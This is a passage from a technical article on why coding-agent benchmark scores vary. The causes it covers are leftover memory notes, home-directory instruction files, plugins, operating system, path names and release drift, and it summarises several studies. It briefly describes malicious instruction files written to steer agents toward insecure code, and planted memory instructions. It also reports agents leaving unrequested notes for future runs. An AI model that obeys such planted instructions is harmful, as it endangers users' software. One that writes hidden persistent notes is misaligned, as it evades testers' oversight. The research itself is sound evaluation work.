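The result also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. The average pass rate is 60% over two attempts, 66% over five and 68% over ten. It approaches 70% as the number of attempts grows, because the single attempt without notes counts for less. Two teams testing the same agent could publish different pass rates just because one made more attempts.

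The same carryover can bias a comparison between two agents. Suppose a tester compares two models in Claude Code on one machine and one repository, finishing all attempts with the first model before starting the second. If the models are equally good, a single attempt with each gives expected pass rates of 50% and 70%. The second model appears 20 points better because it starts with notes left by the first. With five attempts each, the expected rates are 66% and 70%.

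This can also happen when a tester reruns one agent to measure ordinary variation, because the rerun starts with notes from the first run. Those notes may cause some tasks to flip from fail to pass, and the tester would count those flips as random variation.

### Task order and parallel trials

Notes can also carry over between different tasks. Suppose the agent saves a note during the first task in a repository that the tests need a local database server. It can use the note in every later task in that repository, but it had to complete the first task without it. If another tester runs the tasks in reverse order, the agent does a different task without the note.

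Running the tasks in the same order for every agent does not solve this, because some agents may write more useful notes than others. Shuffling the order stops the same tasks from always having the advantage, but it does not remove the average gain from shared notes. It also makes scores vary more between runs, because different tasks benefit from the notes each time.

The number of trials run in parallel, which testers usually choose to save time, also affects the result. In the invented example, suppose notes become available only when a trial ends. Five attempts that start together all begin without notes, so their average is 50%. If the tester runs two at a time, two attempts start without notes and three start with them, for an average of 62%. Running one at a time gives 66%.

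Real trials are more complicated because Claude Code reads and writes memory files throughout a session. Soldani explains that it also reloads the notes from disk whenever it summarises a long conversation. A trial that started with no notes could therefore pick up notes that another trial wrote after it began. Whether this happens would depend on how fast each trial runs and when its conversation gets long enough to be summarised.

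Parallel trials may also interfere with each other's notes. If two trials rewrite the index at about the same time, one version could replace the other. The documentation does not describe how Claude Code would merge the two versions.

Over a long run, the `MEMORY.md` index may grow past its reading limit. If it does, the text beyond the limit does not load in the next session, and Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file. A late trial may therefore use some of its time and tokens on shortening notes instead of on the task.

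### Why pass@k formulas fail

Many coding benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. This gives:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares five fresh attempts with five attempts in sequence. For a fresh agent with p = 0.5, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. In the invented sequence, the first attempt fails with probability 0.5 and each of the other four with probability 0.3, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3⁴, or 99.6%.

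| Measure | Five fresh attempts | Five attempts with notes carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 66% |
| At least one of the first two passes | 75% | 85% |
| At least one of the five passes | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| All five pass | 3.1% | 12.0% |

Putting the 66% average into the formula gives a pass@5 of 99.5%, which overstates the fresh agent's result. It implies that all five attempts fail in about one of every 220 sets of five, whereas a fresh agent would fail all five in about one of every 32.

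Testers often estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If c of n attempts pass, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one pass:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The method treats every group as equally informative, which is reasonable when all attempts start from the same state.

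With notes, the ten pairs formed by five attempts don't all have the same chance of containing a pass. The chance is 85% for the four pairs that include the first attempt and 91% for the other six, because both attempts in those pairs had notes. The estimate of pass@2 therefore averages 88.6%. This overestimates both the 75% chance for an agent that starts fresh each time and the 85% chance for someone who starts without notes and keeps them for a second attempt.

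The average pass rate also doesn't show how attempts depend on one another. Suppose the first attempt passes half the time and leaves useful notes only when it passes, so that later attempts pass 90% of the time after a first pass and 50% after a first failure. Each later attempt still passes 70% of the time overall, and the average over five attempts is still 66%. But the chance of at least one pass is 96.9%, compared with 99.6% if the attempts were independent. That is the same chance as for an agent that starts fresh each time, because the notes help only when the first attempt has already passed.

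The error bar changes too. Five independent attempts with a 66% pass rate would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points. In this second version of the example, the standard error is about 31 points because the attempts tend to pass or fail together. A tester who used the independent formula would report a score 16 points too high for a fresh agent, with an error bar about a third too small.

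## How much memory changes results and how to measure it

In the invented example, notes raise a pass rate from 50% to 66% because every later attempt gains 20 percentage points. Measured effects are usually smaller. When researchers gave coding agents notes from earlier tasks in the same repository, average pass rates mostly rose or fell by 5 points or less. But on tasks that the agent could solve only with information from an earlier session, memory raised pass rates by more than 30 points.

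Nearly all of this evidence concerns added memory systems. These are separate programs, such as Mem0, that record an agent's work, store extracts and supply them in later sessions. Built-in memory, such as the notes Claude Code writes by default, comes with the product. The two can save different things and supply them at different times, so a result for Mem0 is not an estimate of the effect of Claude Code's notes.

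### Matched runs with and without notes

*VibeMemBench* (2026) compares pairs of runs that differ only in memory. In each condition, mini-SWE-agent attempts 111 coding tasks from 90 repositories four times each. The memory notes come from 3,634 records of an agent's work on other tasks in the same repositories.

The first experiment used one short note per task. The researchers chose notes that had raised the pass rate of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and dropped every task where no note had helped. They then gave the same notes to five other models.

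| Model | No memory | With the chosen note | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

All five intervals include zero. The reference model had improved from 43.2% to 78.6%, but the researchers used those same runs to choose the notes and the tasks, which inflates the gain.

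In the second experiment, four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) processed the repository's history themselves, and each supplied one record before the agent started. Each system was tested with three models, and eleven of the twelve combinations scored no higher than the runs without memory. The changes in score ranged from −5.5 to +2.0 points.

That count is only weak evidence of harm. Just one of the twelve intervals excludes zero, the one for Mem0 with GLM-5, which shows a loss of 5.5 points. One such result in twelve could easily be chance. The four comparisons for each model also share the same no-memory runs, so if those runs happened to go well, all four systems would look worse. The experiment also gives no sign that these systems help on average.

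To test whether any extra text affects results, the researchers also replaced the note with a few sentences about cooking dumplings, a sleeping cat and a closed library. Pass rates fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points in the three models tested, which is within the noise. The irrelevant text also cut GLM-5's steps from 77 to 69, while the useful note cut them to 66. A drop in steps is therefore poor evidence that an agent used what it remembered.

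### Memory systems added to Claude Code

In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a production agent, Claude Code 2.1.170, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model. They turned off the agent's built-in memory in every condition and added one of five memory systems: A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory or Claude-Mem.

For each test task, the agent first solved earlier tasks from the same repository in date order while the memory system recorded notes. The researchers then froze the notes and let the agent read them during three attempts at the test task. They also varied the earlier tasks, using only related ones, a mix of related and unrelated ones, or a longer stretch of up to 35 tasks from the repository.

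The agent first attempted 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times each without memory. The 133 tasks it failed at least twice became improvement tasks, which test whether memory helps where the agent usually fails. Of the 211 it passed at least twice, 50 became preservation tasks, which test whether memory hurts performance on tasks the agent can already do.

| History behind the notes | Improvement tasks passed | Preservation tasks passed |
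|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Related tasks | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 38.8% | 93.5% |
| Longer repository history | 40.0% | 93.3% |

The rows with memory are averages over the five systems. Claude-Mem with the longer history had the best single result on the improvement tasks, 42.6%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 344 tasks gives an overall gain of roughly 1 to 2 points, which is too small to detect reliably with a single run of each condition.

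Chen and colleagues also tried 29 other memory systems, running each once on 150 tasks. Scores ranged from 46.0% to 52.7%, with twenty-two systems above the no-memory average of 47.8% and seven below it. This looks more favourable than the eleven out of twelve in *VibeMemBench*, but 120 of the 150 tasks were improvement tasks, which leave more room for gains. The top score is the best of 29 single runs, so some of its lead is probably luck.

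Memory can change an agent's step count and token use more than its pass rate. When Chen and colleagues put complete records of earlier work into the context instead of notes, the agent took about 34% fewer steps but read 2.5 to 5 times as many input tokens. Its pass rate on improvement tasks reached at most 39.6%, no better than with notes.

### How an average of zero hides gains and losses

In *VibeMemBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate was 67.1% both without memory and with the chosen notes. With the notes, the model gained 26 passes on the 62 tasks it had failed at least once without memory and lost 26 on the 49 tasks it had always passed.

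Some of this pattern would appear without any memory, because of regression to the mean. A task that passed all four attempts can only stay level or fall in the next four, so a group of such tasks will tend to lose passes. The runs with irrelevant text give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In those runs, the same model gained 7 passes on the harder tasks and lost 22 on the easier ones. The useful notes therefore seem to have helped on harder tasks, while most of the losses on easier tasks may have had little to do with what the notes contained.

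An irrelevant memory record can make a model fail a task it otherwise solves. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved one task in the Python library aiohttp in all four attempts. With A-MEM, a 334-line record about a different issue led it to edit the wrong file, and it failed all four attempts. With a one-line record from Mem0, it still passed all four.

Chen and colleagues measure gains and losses separately. Each task has three attempts without memory and three with it, which makes nine possible pairs. Rescue is the share of pairs in which only the attempt with memory passes, and Harm is the share in which only the attempt without memory passes. It follows that:

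pass rate with memory − pass rate without memory = Rescue − Harm

For MemOS with the longer history, Rescue and Harm on the improvement tasks were both 9.9%, so the pass rate did not change.

Two identical agents would also show some Rescue and Harm, because some tasks pass on one run and fail on another. The published counts allow a rough estimate of these rates. Of the 133 improvement tasks, 68 failed all three attempts without memory, and the totals imply that 29 to 35 passed all three, which leaves 30 to 36 with mixed results. For a task with mixed results, two of the three possible pairs of attempts disagree, so a random pair has a one-in-three chance of looking like a rescue and the same chance of looking like harm. Averaged over all 133 tasks, the expected rates of Rescue and Harm are each between 7.5% and 9%.

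The five memory systems averaged 11.5% to 11.7% for Rescue, which is above this baseline. They averaged only 7% to 8% for Harm, so ordinary variation could produce as much Harm as the study found. Chen and colleagues found better evidence of damage by reading the agent's work. On 76 tasks that the agent always solved without memory, they found 115 failed attempts in which a note had visibly shaped the wrong decision, about 3% of the attempts with memory on those tasks. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong part of the code.

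Chen and colleagues used one set of runs to sort the tasks into improvement and preservation groups, and a separate set to measure the no-memory pass rate. If they had used the same runs for both, regression to the mean would have made memory look better on the improvement tasks and worse on the preservation tasks.

### Tasks that need an earlier session

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) contains 60 tasks that depend on information the agent cannot work out from the code. In a typical task, a reviewer in an early session says that future exports must contain an arbitrary marker. In the third session, the agent has to produce an export without being told about the marker again, and a hidden test checks for the exact marker.

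The agent, Codex CLI 0.142.0 with GPT-5.5, attempted each task three times per condition. Each condition began with its own empty memory store, so notes could not carry over between conditions. In a follow-up experiment with rules fixed in advance, the agent passed 21 of 180 attempts (12%) without memory. It passed 82 (46%) when a simple program stored the earlier events word for word, 83 (46%) when Singh's system added structured notes, and 97 (54%) with Mem0 set to store the text literally. All three clearly beat no memory, but the experiment does not show that any of them is better than the others.

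These figures show how much memory can change results when a task depends on it, but they are little help in predicting its effect on an ordinary benchmark, whose tasks an agent can solve from the code and the prompt.

On six of the tasks in Singh's first experiment, the earlier sessions offered a false lesson or too little evidence to act on. The agent passed all 18 attempts at these tasks without memory and none with word-for-word memory, even though its overall pass rate was 38 points higher with that memory. Singh does not count these tasks as evidence that memory helps, because the agent already passed every attempt without it, but they show that a large average gain can hide complete failure on a few tasks.

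### Comparing an agent with itself

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a narrower kind of memory on a small model, a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B. When the harness shortened a conversation that had grown too long, it also put back the latest finding from a helper agent that explores the code. This reminder does not carry over to the next task.

On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. The result reversed on the 50 tasks Renor then added, where the agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.3 to +6.3 percentage points.

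The study's most useful result for other testers comes from running the same condition twice. When Renor reran the 48 tasks without the reminder, the agent solved 28 instead of 25. Rerunning alone had gained three tasks, almost as many as the four the reminder had appeared to gain. Nine of the 48 tasks changed outcome between the two runs, a flip rate of 19%. At that rate, one run per condition on 48 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 18 percentage points or more.

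The reminder, its instructions and a note-taking tool also added about 2,000 tokens to every request. On one of the three computing platforms, the harness had to shorten the conversation 45 times instead of 23.

### The missing measurement for built-in memory

None of these studies measures how much a product's built-in memory changes a benchmark score when a tester leaves it on by accident. *MemHarmBench* (2026) keeps Claude Code's memory between conversations, but it tests whether planted instructions survive, not how ordinary notes affect a score.

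The results for added memory do not set an upper limit on this effect either. Chen and colleagues removed earlier tasks that revealed the solution, and *VibeMemBench* kept each task out of its own history. A tester who repeats a benchmark without clearing the notes lacks these safeguards, so the agent may have notes from an earlier attempt at the same task.

It is also unclear how often agents write notes during a benchmark. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 twelve times on one feature for the Apache Camel project. Claude Code never created its built-in memory directory, so it had no notes there to carry over. Renor's model wrote notes in only 6 of 48 runs, although it had been told to write them.

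*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two near misses in which coding agents, without being asked, left memory notes addressed to "future runs", and advises testers to check an agent's persistent memory after every run. Before the main test, Renor found that a wrong file path would have let tasks running at the same time share their notes.

Saha's study also shows why findings about added memory may not transfer to built-in memory. In one run, Saha put four relevant facts in an added memory store and told the agent about it, but the agent never looked there in 114 turns. Claude Code's built-in index loads automatically, so the agent doesn't have to decide to open it.

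### Four memory conditions

A tester studying memory deliberately can choose among four starting conditions. The last column applies the invented example to five attempts, assuming the memory feature has no effect when the memory is empty.

| Condition | Notes at the start of each trial | What the pass rate estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None, and the feature is disabled | The agent without a memory feature | 50% |
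| On but empty | None, but the agent may write some, which the tester then deletes | A new user's first session | 50% |
| On and seeded | The same fixed copy every time | The agent with those particular notes | 70% |
| Accumulating | Whatever the earlier trials left | The agent over that sequence of tasks | 66% |

For Claude Code, Soldani lists the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1` for the first condition. For the seeded condition, the tester can restore the same copy of the memory directory before each trial. In Codex, turning off note creation alone is enough.

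Comparing "on but empty" with "off" shows what the feature does when there is nothing to remember. It may add instructions and tools to the context, and the agent may spend time writing notes. This effect can be large. In Saha's pilot, six runs with an added memory system made 42% fewer tool calls and cost 30% less than runs without it, even though the memory was empty in five of the six. The added software also included a code search tool, which probably explains most of the saving. A tester who compared only "off" with "seeded" would have attributed the saving to the notes.

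Comparing the "seeded" condition with "on but empty" isolates the effect of reading notes, as long as the tester either allows writing in both or blocks it in both. Otherwise, the difference also includes the effect of writing notes. Blocking writes in both conditions gives the cleaner test, because an agent that can write may reread its new notes later in a long trial.

Memory writing needs two comparisons of its own. Testers can measure its overhead during a trial by starting with an empty memory and allowing writing in only one condition. They can measure the quality of the notes by giving the same agent notes from different writers and keeping everything else fixed. The two experiments in *VibeMemBench* allow this second kind of comparison. GLM-5 passed 57.4% of attempts with the chosen notes and between 49.5% and 57.0% with records from the four memory systems.

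Results from a test seeded with one copy of an agent's notes apply only to those notes. Chen and colleagues built one set of notes for each combination of system, history and task, then attempted the task three times with those notes. This shows how much results vary when an agent reads the same notes, but not how much they would vary if the agent had written different notes. A tester who wants to evaluate the memory feature in general should build several sets of notes, each from a separate run.

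### Testing memory over a sequence of tasks

The accumulating condition is the closest to everyday use but the hardest to interpret, because its difference from "on but empty" combines the effects of writing memory, reading it and task order. *No Reset* (2026) uses this design for 420 repository tasks in 11 sequences, ordered by the project's history. Before each task, the researchers restore the repository to the right starting point but keep the conversation and the agent's home files. If a server fails, they repeat the attempt so that the fault does not affect later tasks.

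Restoring the repository matters because an agent can leave behind damage as well as notes. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, keeps application state between sessions, so earlier mistakes can leave objects changed or missing. A later failure may come from that damage rather than from what the assistant remembered. To isolate the effect of the notes, a tester would reset everything, including the conversation, except the memory directory.

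Tasks in a sequence share notes, so an error bar calculated as if the results of the 420 tasks in *No Reset* were independent will usually be too small. A safer method is to calculate one difference per sequence and then measure how much those differences vary.

The same design could measure accidental carryover. A tester would run a production agent with its built-in memory on, clearing the notes after every trial in one condition and keeping them in the other. Both conditions would use the same task order and run over the same hours. A third set of runs, also with the notes cleared, would show how much results ordinarily vary.

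The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. Liu and Han found a flip rate of 7% for one model on their larger set of tasks. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,370 pairs of trials, or just over three runs of 445 tasks in each condition. Shared notes would probably increase the number needed. By the same formula, a 16-point effect like the one in the invented example would need only about 20 pairs, though an exact test would require more because so few tasks would flip.

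## What an agent picks up from the machine it runs on

Clearing an agent's notes before each trial removes only what the agent wrote. Personal instructions, plugins and settings files left by people and installers stay on the machine and can affect the trial. A developer may have added them months ago for everyday work, and many sit outside the repository that the tester resets.

### What a scripted start loads

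Adapters usually start Claude Code with `claude -p`, which takes a prompt, works without further input and exits. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically*, this command loads the same context as an interactive session, including anything set up in the working directory or in `~/.claude`, the agent's folder in the user's home directory. Bare mode, a separate option, skips these sources.

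Claude Code may load all of the following for a scripted trial:

- settings files, which can also set environment variables
- instruction files from the organisation, the user and the project
- the index of the agent's own notes
- skills, which are instructions for one kind of task (the model first sees a name and description, and the full text loads if the task matches)
- hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as after each file edit
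- external tool servers, which give the model extra tools, such as access to an issue tracker
- plugins, which are packages that can contain skills, hooks, tool servers and other additions

A settings file can also override the values the adapter sets. According to Anthropic, if the shell and a settings file both set the same environment variable, Claude Code normally uses the value in the file. The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`, which controls how much reasoning the model does, also takes priority over the `--effort` command-line option. A tester could therefore request high effort in every trial and get a lower level that someone had saved in a settings file in the home directory. The `--model` option, however, overrides the matching variable.

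### Where instruction files come from

Claude Code's instruction files are called CLAUDE.md. An administrator can install one for the whole organisation, a user can keep a personal one in `~/.claude`, and a project can have its own. CLAUDE.local.md holds one person's preferences for one project. Claude Code also looks for project and local files in every directory above the working directory. Anthropic says that Claude Code joins all the files it finds instead of letting one replace another.

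Suppose Lee runs trials in `/home/lee/bench/task-17` and has left a CLAUDE.md from another experiment in the parent directory, `/home/lee/bench`. That file will load in every trial. Because it is outside the repository, making a fresh clone does not remove it, and comparing the repository's files before and after a trial does not reveal it. On a company laptop, the organisation's CLAUDE.md also loads, and the user's own settings cannot exclude it.

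Instruction files in subdirectories load only when the agent reads a file there, so the agent can receive different instructions in two trials of the same task if it reads files in different subdirectories.

A user's past answer to an approval prompt can affect what the agent reads in later sessions. An instruction file can import other files, and the first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval. If the user declines, the import stays off and Claude Code does not ask again. Another tester who approved it would have the imported text in every later session.

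Codex and several other agents use the name AGENTS.md instead. According to Anthropic's documentation in September 2026, Claude Code read AGENTS.md only if a CLAUDE.md imported it. Newer releases do read it, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. In those releases, Lee's forgotten file would add its own text and also stop the agent from reading the repository's AGENTS.md. The personal file in `~/.claude` does not stop the agent from reading AGENTS.md.

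Codex takes at most one instruction file per directory and, by default, stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, according to Augment Code, a company with its own coding agent. Codex is most likely to omit the file in the deepest directory, which means that long general instructions can displace the ones written for the code it is about to edit.

### Ordinary instruction files and pass rates

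*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three ways of giving agents a repository's instructions. The tasks came from real code changes in three Python projects, and hidden tests checked the results. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition. The totals exclude three Claude Code attempts that could not be scored.

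| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in the context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Separate pages that the agent could open | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant. Khatri estimates that the true differences are below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but calls these limits descriptive because the study is so small. In simulations with 17 tasks, the study would have detected a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

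On most tasks, the instructions also had little chance to affect the result, because the agent either passed every attempt or failed every attempt in all three conditions. Six of the 15 shared tasks had mixed results for only one agent, so tasks chosen to be informative for Codex may reveal little about Claude Code.

The instructions did seem to change how Claude Code worked on one project, a compiler called opshin. The project's file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code averaged 3.67 full test runs and 2,689 seconds per attempt. With the file in its context, it averaged 2.44 runs and 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the difference after looking through the results, so it needs a separate test. It suggests that an instruction file could affect a trial with a time limit without making the agent any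 better at writing code.

Khatri ran Claude Code in bare mode and inserted the instructions directly, so the study tests the effect of the text. It does not test the normal loading process, which can also add files from parent directories and the home directory to the context.

### One sentence in the home directory

Khatri's study used accurate instructions, while Xu and Wu (2026) tested outdated ones in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and logging in the code. The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices.

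In half of the runs, Xu and Wu also used one sentence in the personal instruction file in the home directory to tell the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to report any inconsistencies. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice with the sentence and twice without it, making 320 runs in total.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
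|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that matched the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that passed the tests, without the sentence | 100% | 78.8% |
| Runs that passed the tests, with the sentence | 100% | 100% |

Across both agents, the sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code by 87.2 points, with a 95% interval from 83.6 to 90.9. The repositories were identical in the two conditions, so two testers could clone the same version of one of these projects and get Codex pass rates 21 points apart because of a single line in one tester's home directory.

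Codex failed because it sometimes rewrote working code to match the outdated file. It did this in 20 of the 80 runs that lacked the sentence, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests, 17 of those 20 runs failed. Many benchmarks also apply their own tests after the agent finishes, so they would count such a rewrite as a failure.

Claude Code passed every run in both conditions, even though the sentence reversed most of its choices. A tester who looked only at test results would have missed the effect. In 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Claude Code reported the conflict in its final message, but it still usually followed the file.

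Xu and Wu think agents follow the file rather than the code because the harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn in training to rank lower. The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because the experiment did not vary how the file arrived.

These effects are probably much larger than a typical benchmark would show, because Xu and Wu designed every project to contain several conflicts. But outdated instruction files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 356 public repositories, in which a checker found that 23% had instruction files referring to missing code. A reference to a deleted function is usually a smaller problem than an instruction to use the wrong convention throughout a project.

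### Instruction files that encourage insecure code

An instruction file can also be malicious. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. The "memory files" in the title are CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, not the notes an agent writes for itself. They tested Claude Code with one model and OpenCode with two on 36 C and C++ tasks. Each agent completed each task once without a file, once with a moderately worded file and once with a forceful one.

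The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 points, and four of the six changes were increases. With one attempt per condition, a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points, could be chance. The individual tasks show no clear effect either. Of 204 pairs of attempts with and without a file, 30 differed in security, and the attempt with the file was the secure one in 15 of those.

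The experiment was too small to show that such files are harmless. It also had no condition with an ordinary instruction file, so it could not have separated the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of having any file.

An agent's final message may not show testers what influenced it. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode mentioned it mostly in its reasoning. In 18 sessions, an agent's reasoning described the file as an attack, but the agent named the file in its final message in only four of them.

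### How a plugin reaches a trial

Instruction files change what the model reads. Plugins can also change which tools it has. In Claude Code, a plugin gets from its developer to a trial in five steps, according to Anthropic:

1. The user registers a marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins. Claude Code makes Anthropic's official marketplace available automatically.
2. The user installs a plugin for all of their projects, for everyone working on one repository, or only for themselves in that repository. Administrators can also install plugins that users cannot change.
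3. When a session starts, Claude Code loads the enabled plugins. Any tool servers they contain start automatically, and their tools appear alongside the others.
4. After a random delay of up to ten minutes, Claude Code checks for updates and saves any new versions to disk. The running session keeps the old versions.
5. The next session loads the new versions.

This updating is plugin sync. It is on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones.

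Because the delay is random, a plugin can change version in the middle of a run. Suppose an update is waiting, trials take three minutes each and run one after another in the same home directory, and every delay up to ten minutes is equally likely. Each trial has a 30% chance of reaching the check, so the chance that none of the first three reaches it is 0.7³, or 34%. One run might switch to the new version after its first trial and an identical run after its fifth.

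By default, Claude Code installs marketplace plugins in the background, so a scripted trial may begin before they are ready. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SYNC_PLUGIN_INSTALL` makes it wait for them. The event stream then shows when installation starts and ends, and which marketplaces succeeded or failed.

A plugin can fail to load, for example because it needs a different version of another plugin. Claude Code then leaves it out of the list of loaded plugins in the start-up record and adds an entry to a field called `plugin_errors`, which appears only when there are errors. A plugin that nobody installed may produce no error, so testers should compare the list of loaded plugins with the list they expect.

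An agent can have different tools in two trials even when the prompt, model and repository are the same. For example, a plugin can connect Claude Code to a language server, a program that checks code for errors as someone edits it. If the plugin loads and the agent makes a type error, it sees a warning immediately and can fix the mistake. If the plugin fails to load, or the language server is missing from the machine, the agent may not discover the error until it builds the project several steps later, if at all.

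Auggie, the agent from Augment Code, updates its plugin marketplaces in the background when a user starts it interactively. It stops trying after 15 seconds and logs any failure without telling the user, so a slow connection could leave one tester with older plugins than the others.

### How often plugins change

*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) studies 1,926 GitHub repositories that host Claude Code marketplaces. It includes only repositories with at least ten stars, which left 8,351 plugins and 77,773 commits (saved changes) that affected plugin files.

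Monthly commits rose from 2,923 in October 2025, when Anthropic launched the marketplace system, to 25,618 in March 2026. Part of that growth came from new repositories, so it does not mean each plugin changed nine times as often. The median repository had 13 plugin commits in total, or about two a month if it was created at launch. Only 6% of repositories had a single commit.

Hereiz and colleagues classify 39.6% of the commits as new features, compared with 17.2% in an earlier study of conventional open-source software. A plugin can therefore gain instructions or tools between two runs while keeping the same name.

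The study counts changes that developers made, not updates that reached users. Most of these marketplaces are third-party, and automatic updates are off by default for those. The risk is greater when an adapter installs the latest version of each plugin at the start of every trial, because any change takes effect immediately.

### Accumulating skills and agents

Developers who install plugins over several months collect skills and specialist agents that most tasks do not need. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these extras hinder the agent. In one condition, the agent had only the skills or specialist agents that matched the task. In the other, it had all those introduced up to that stage. The tasks came from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office workflows, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers work with many kinds of professional software.

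Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave these pass rates:

| What accumulated | Tasks | Only what matched the task | Everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 29.3% ± 0.8 | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| Skills | Agents' Last Exam | 13.2% ± 0.0 | 13.2% ± 1.2 |
| Specialist agents | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 10.6% ± 1.1 |
| Specialist agents | Agents' Last Exam | 16.9% ± 2.0 | 15.3% ± 3.3 |

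Every change is smaller than the larger of the two uncertainties beside it, so the results show no clear benefit or harm. A difference of a few points is still possible.

The collections were small. The largest had 13 skills or 24 specialist agents, whereas Hereiz and colleagues found one marketplace with 417 plugins. Also, when Claude Code had only the matching skills, it used just 15% of them, so adding more may have had little chance to affect the outcome.

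Extra tools can increase an agent's token use without changing its pass rate much. When Codex with GPT-5 had the full collection of tools instead of only the necessary ones, its pass rate on Agents' Last Exam rose from 11.6% to 12.2%, and its token use rose by 23%.

Ke and colleagues also measured whether agents lost the ability to solve earlier tasks as the collection grew. The largest fall was 34.7%, for Codex with specialist agents on Agents' Last Exam. This is a relative change, and Codex initially passed only about 5% of those tasks. The fall could therefore mean losing just one or two tasks, so it is weak evidence of a serious problem.

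### The operating system and the words in a path

A machine can influence an agent even without a plugin or instruction file, because agents usually receive the name of the operating system and the working directory at the start of a session. Microsoft ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models, and several chose .NET, Microsoft's software platform, on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The operating system mattered most when the prompt left the choice open, as in "build a REST API".

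The operating system also determines which command shell the agent uses. Microsoft found that models work more fluently and recover from errors more reliably in the shells common on Linux and macOS than in PowerShell on Windows. An agent may therefore perform worse for developers who use Windows than it did when tested in a Linux container.

Directory names can have a similar effect. Microsoft's engineers noticed that agents tended to skip authentication and simplify error handling when the path contained words such as "test", "demo" or "poc" (proof of concept), possibly because they treated the project as temporary. A tester who keeps trials in a folder called `test-workspace` could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores security by default.

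Microsoft published no pass rates or run counts for any of these findings, so they are observations rather than controlled estimates. The same applies to the test in which an agent chose Azure under the username "azureuser", because Microsoft reported no matching test under a neutral username.

A simple controlled test would use the same container and prompt and change only the username, alternating between "azureuser" and a neutral name so that both were tested over the same hours. If the agent chose Azure 50% of the time under the neutral name and 70% under "azureuser", about 90 runs with each name would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

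## How new releases change an agent while the model stays fixed

A tester who cleans the home directory, removes the plugins and chooses a neutral username can still get a different agent a week later because the program has updated itself. This is one form of version drift, a change in the agent program or the services behind it while the product name stays the same. The tester can't prevent changes to the vendor's servers, but can usually choose which release of the program to run.

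### What a release can change

*AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of post-production tasks, ran five harnesses at fixed versions and lists the built-in defaults that come with a version number. They include the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the sampling settings, the maximum response length and the retry rules. A new release can change any of these without changing the model:

- **System prompt:** A release may add, remove or reword instructions.
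- **Tools:** A rewritten search tool may return more text or different files, which affects what the agent does next.
- **Default reasoning effort:** The program uses this level when the tester does not choose one.
- **Context trimming:** The program may shorten or delete older parts of the conversation sooner than before.
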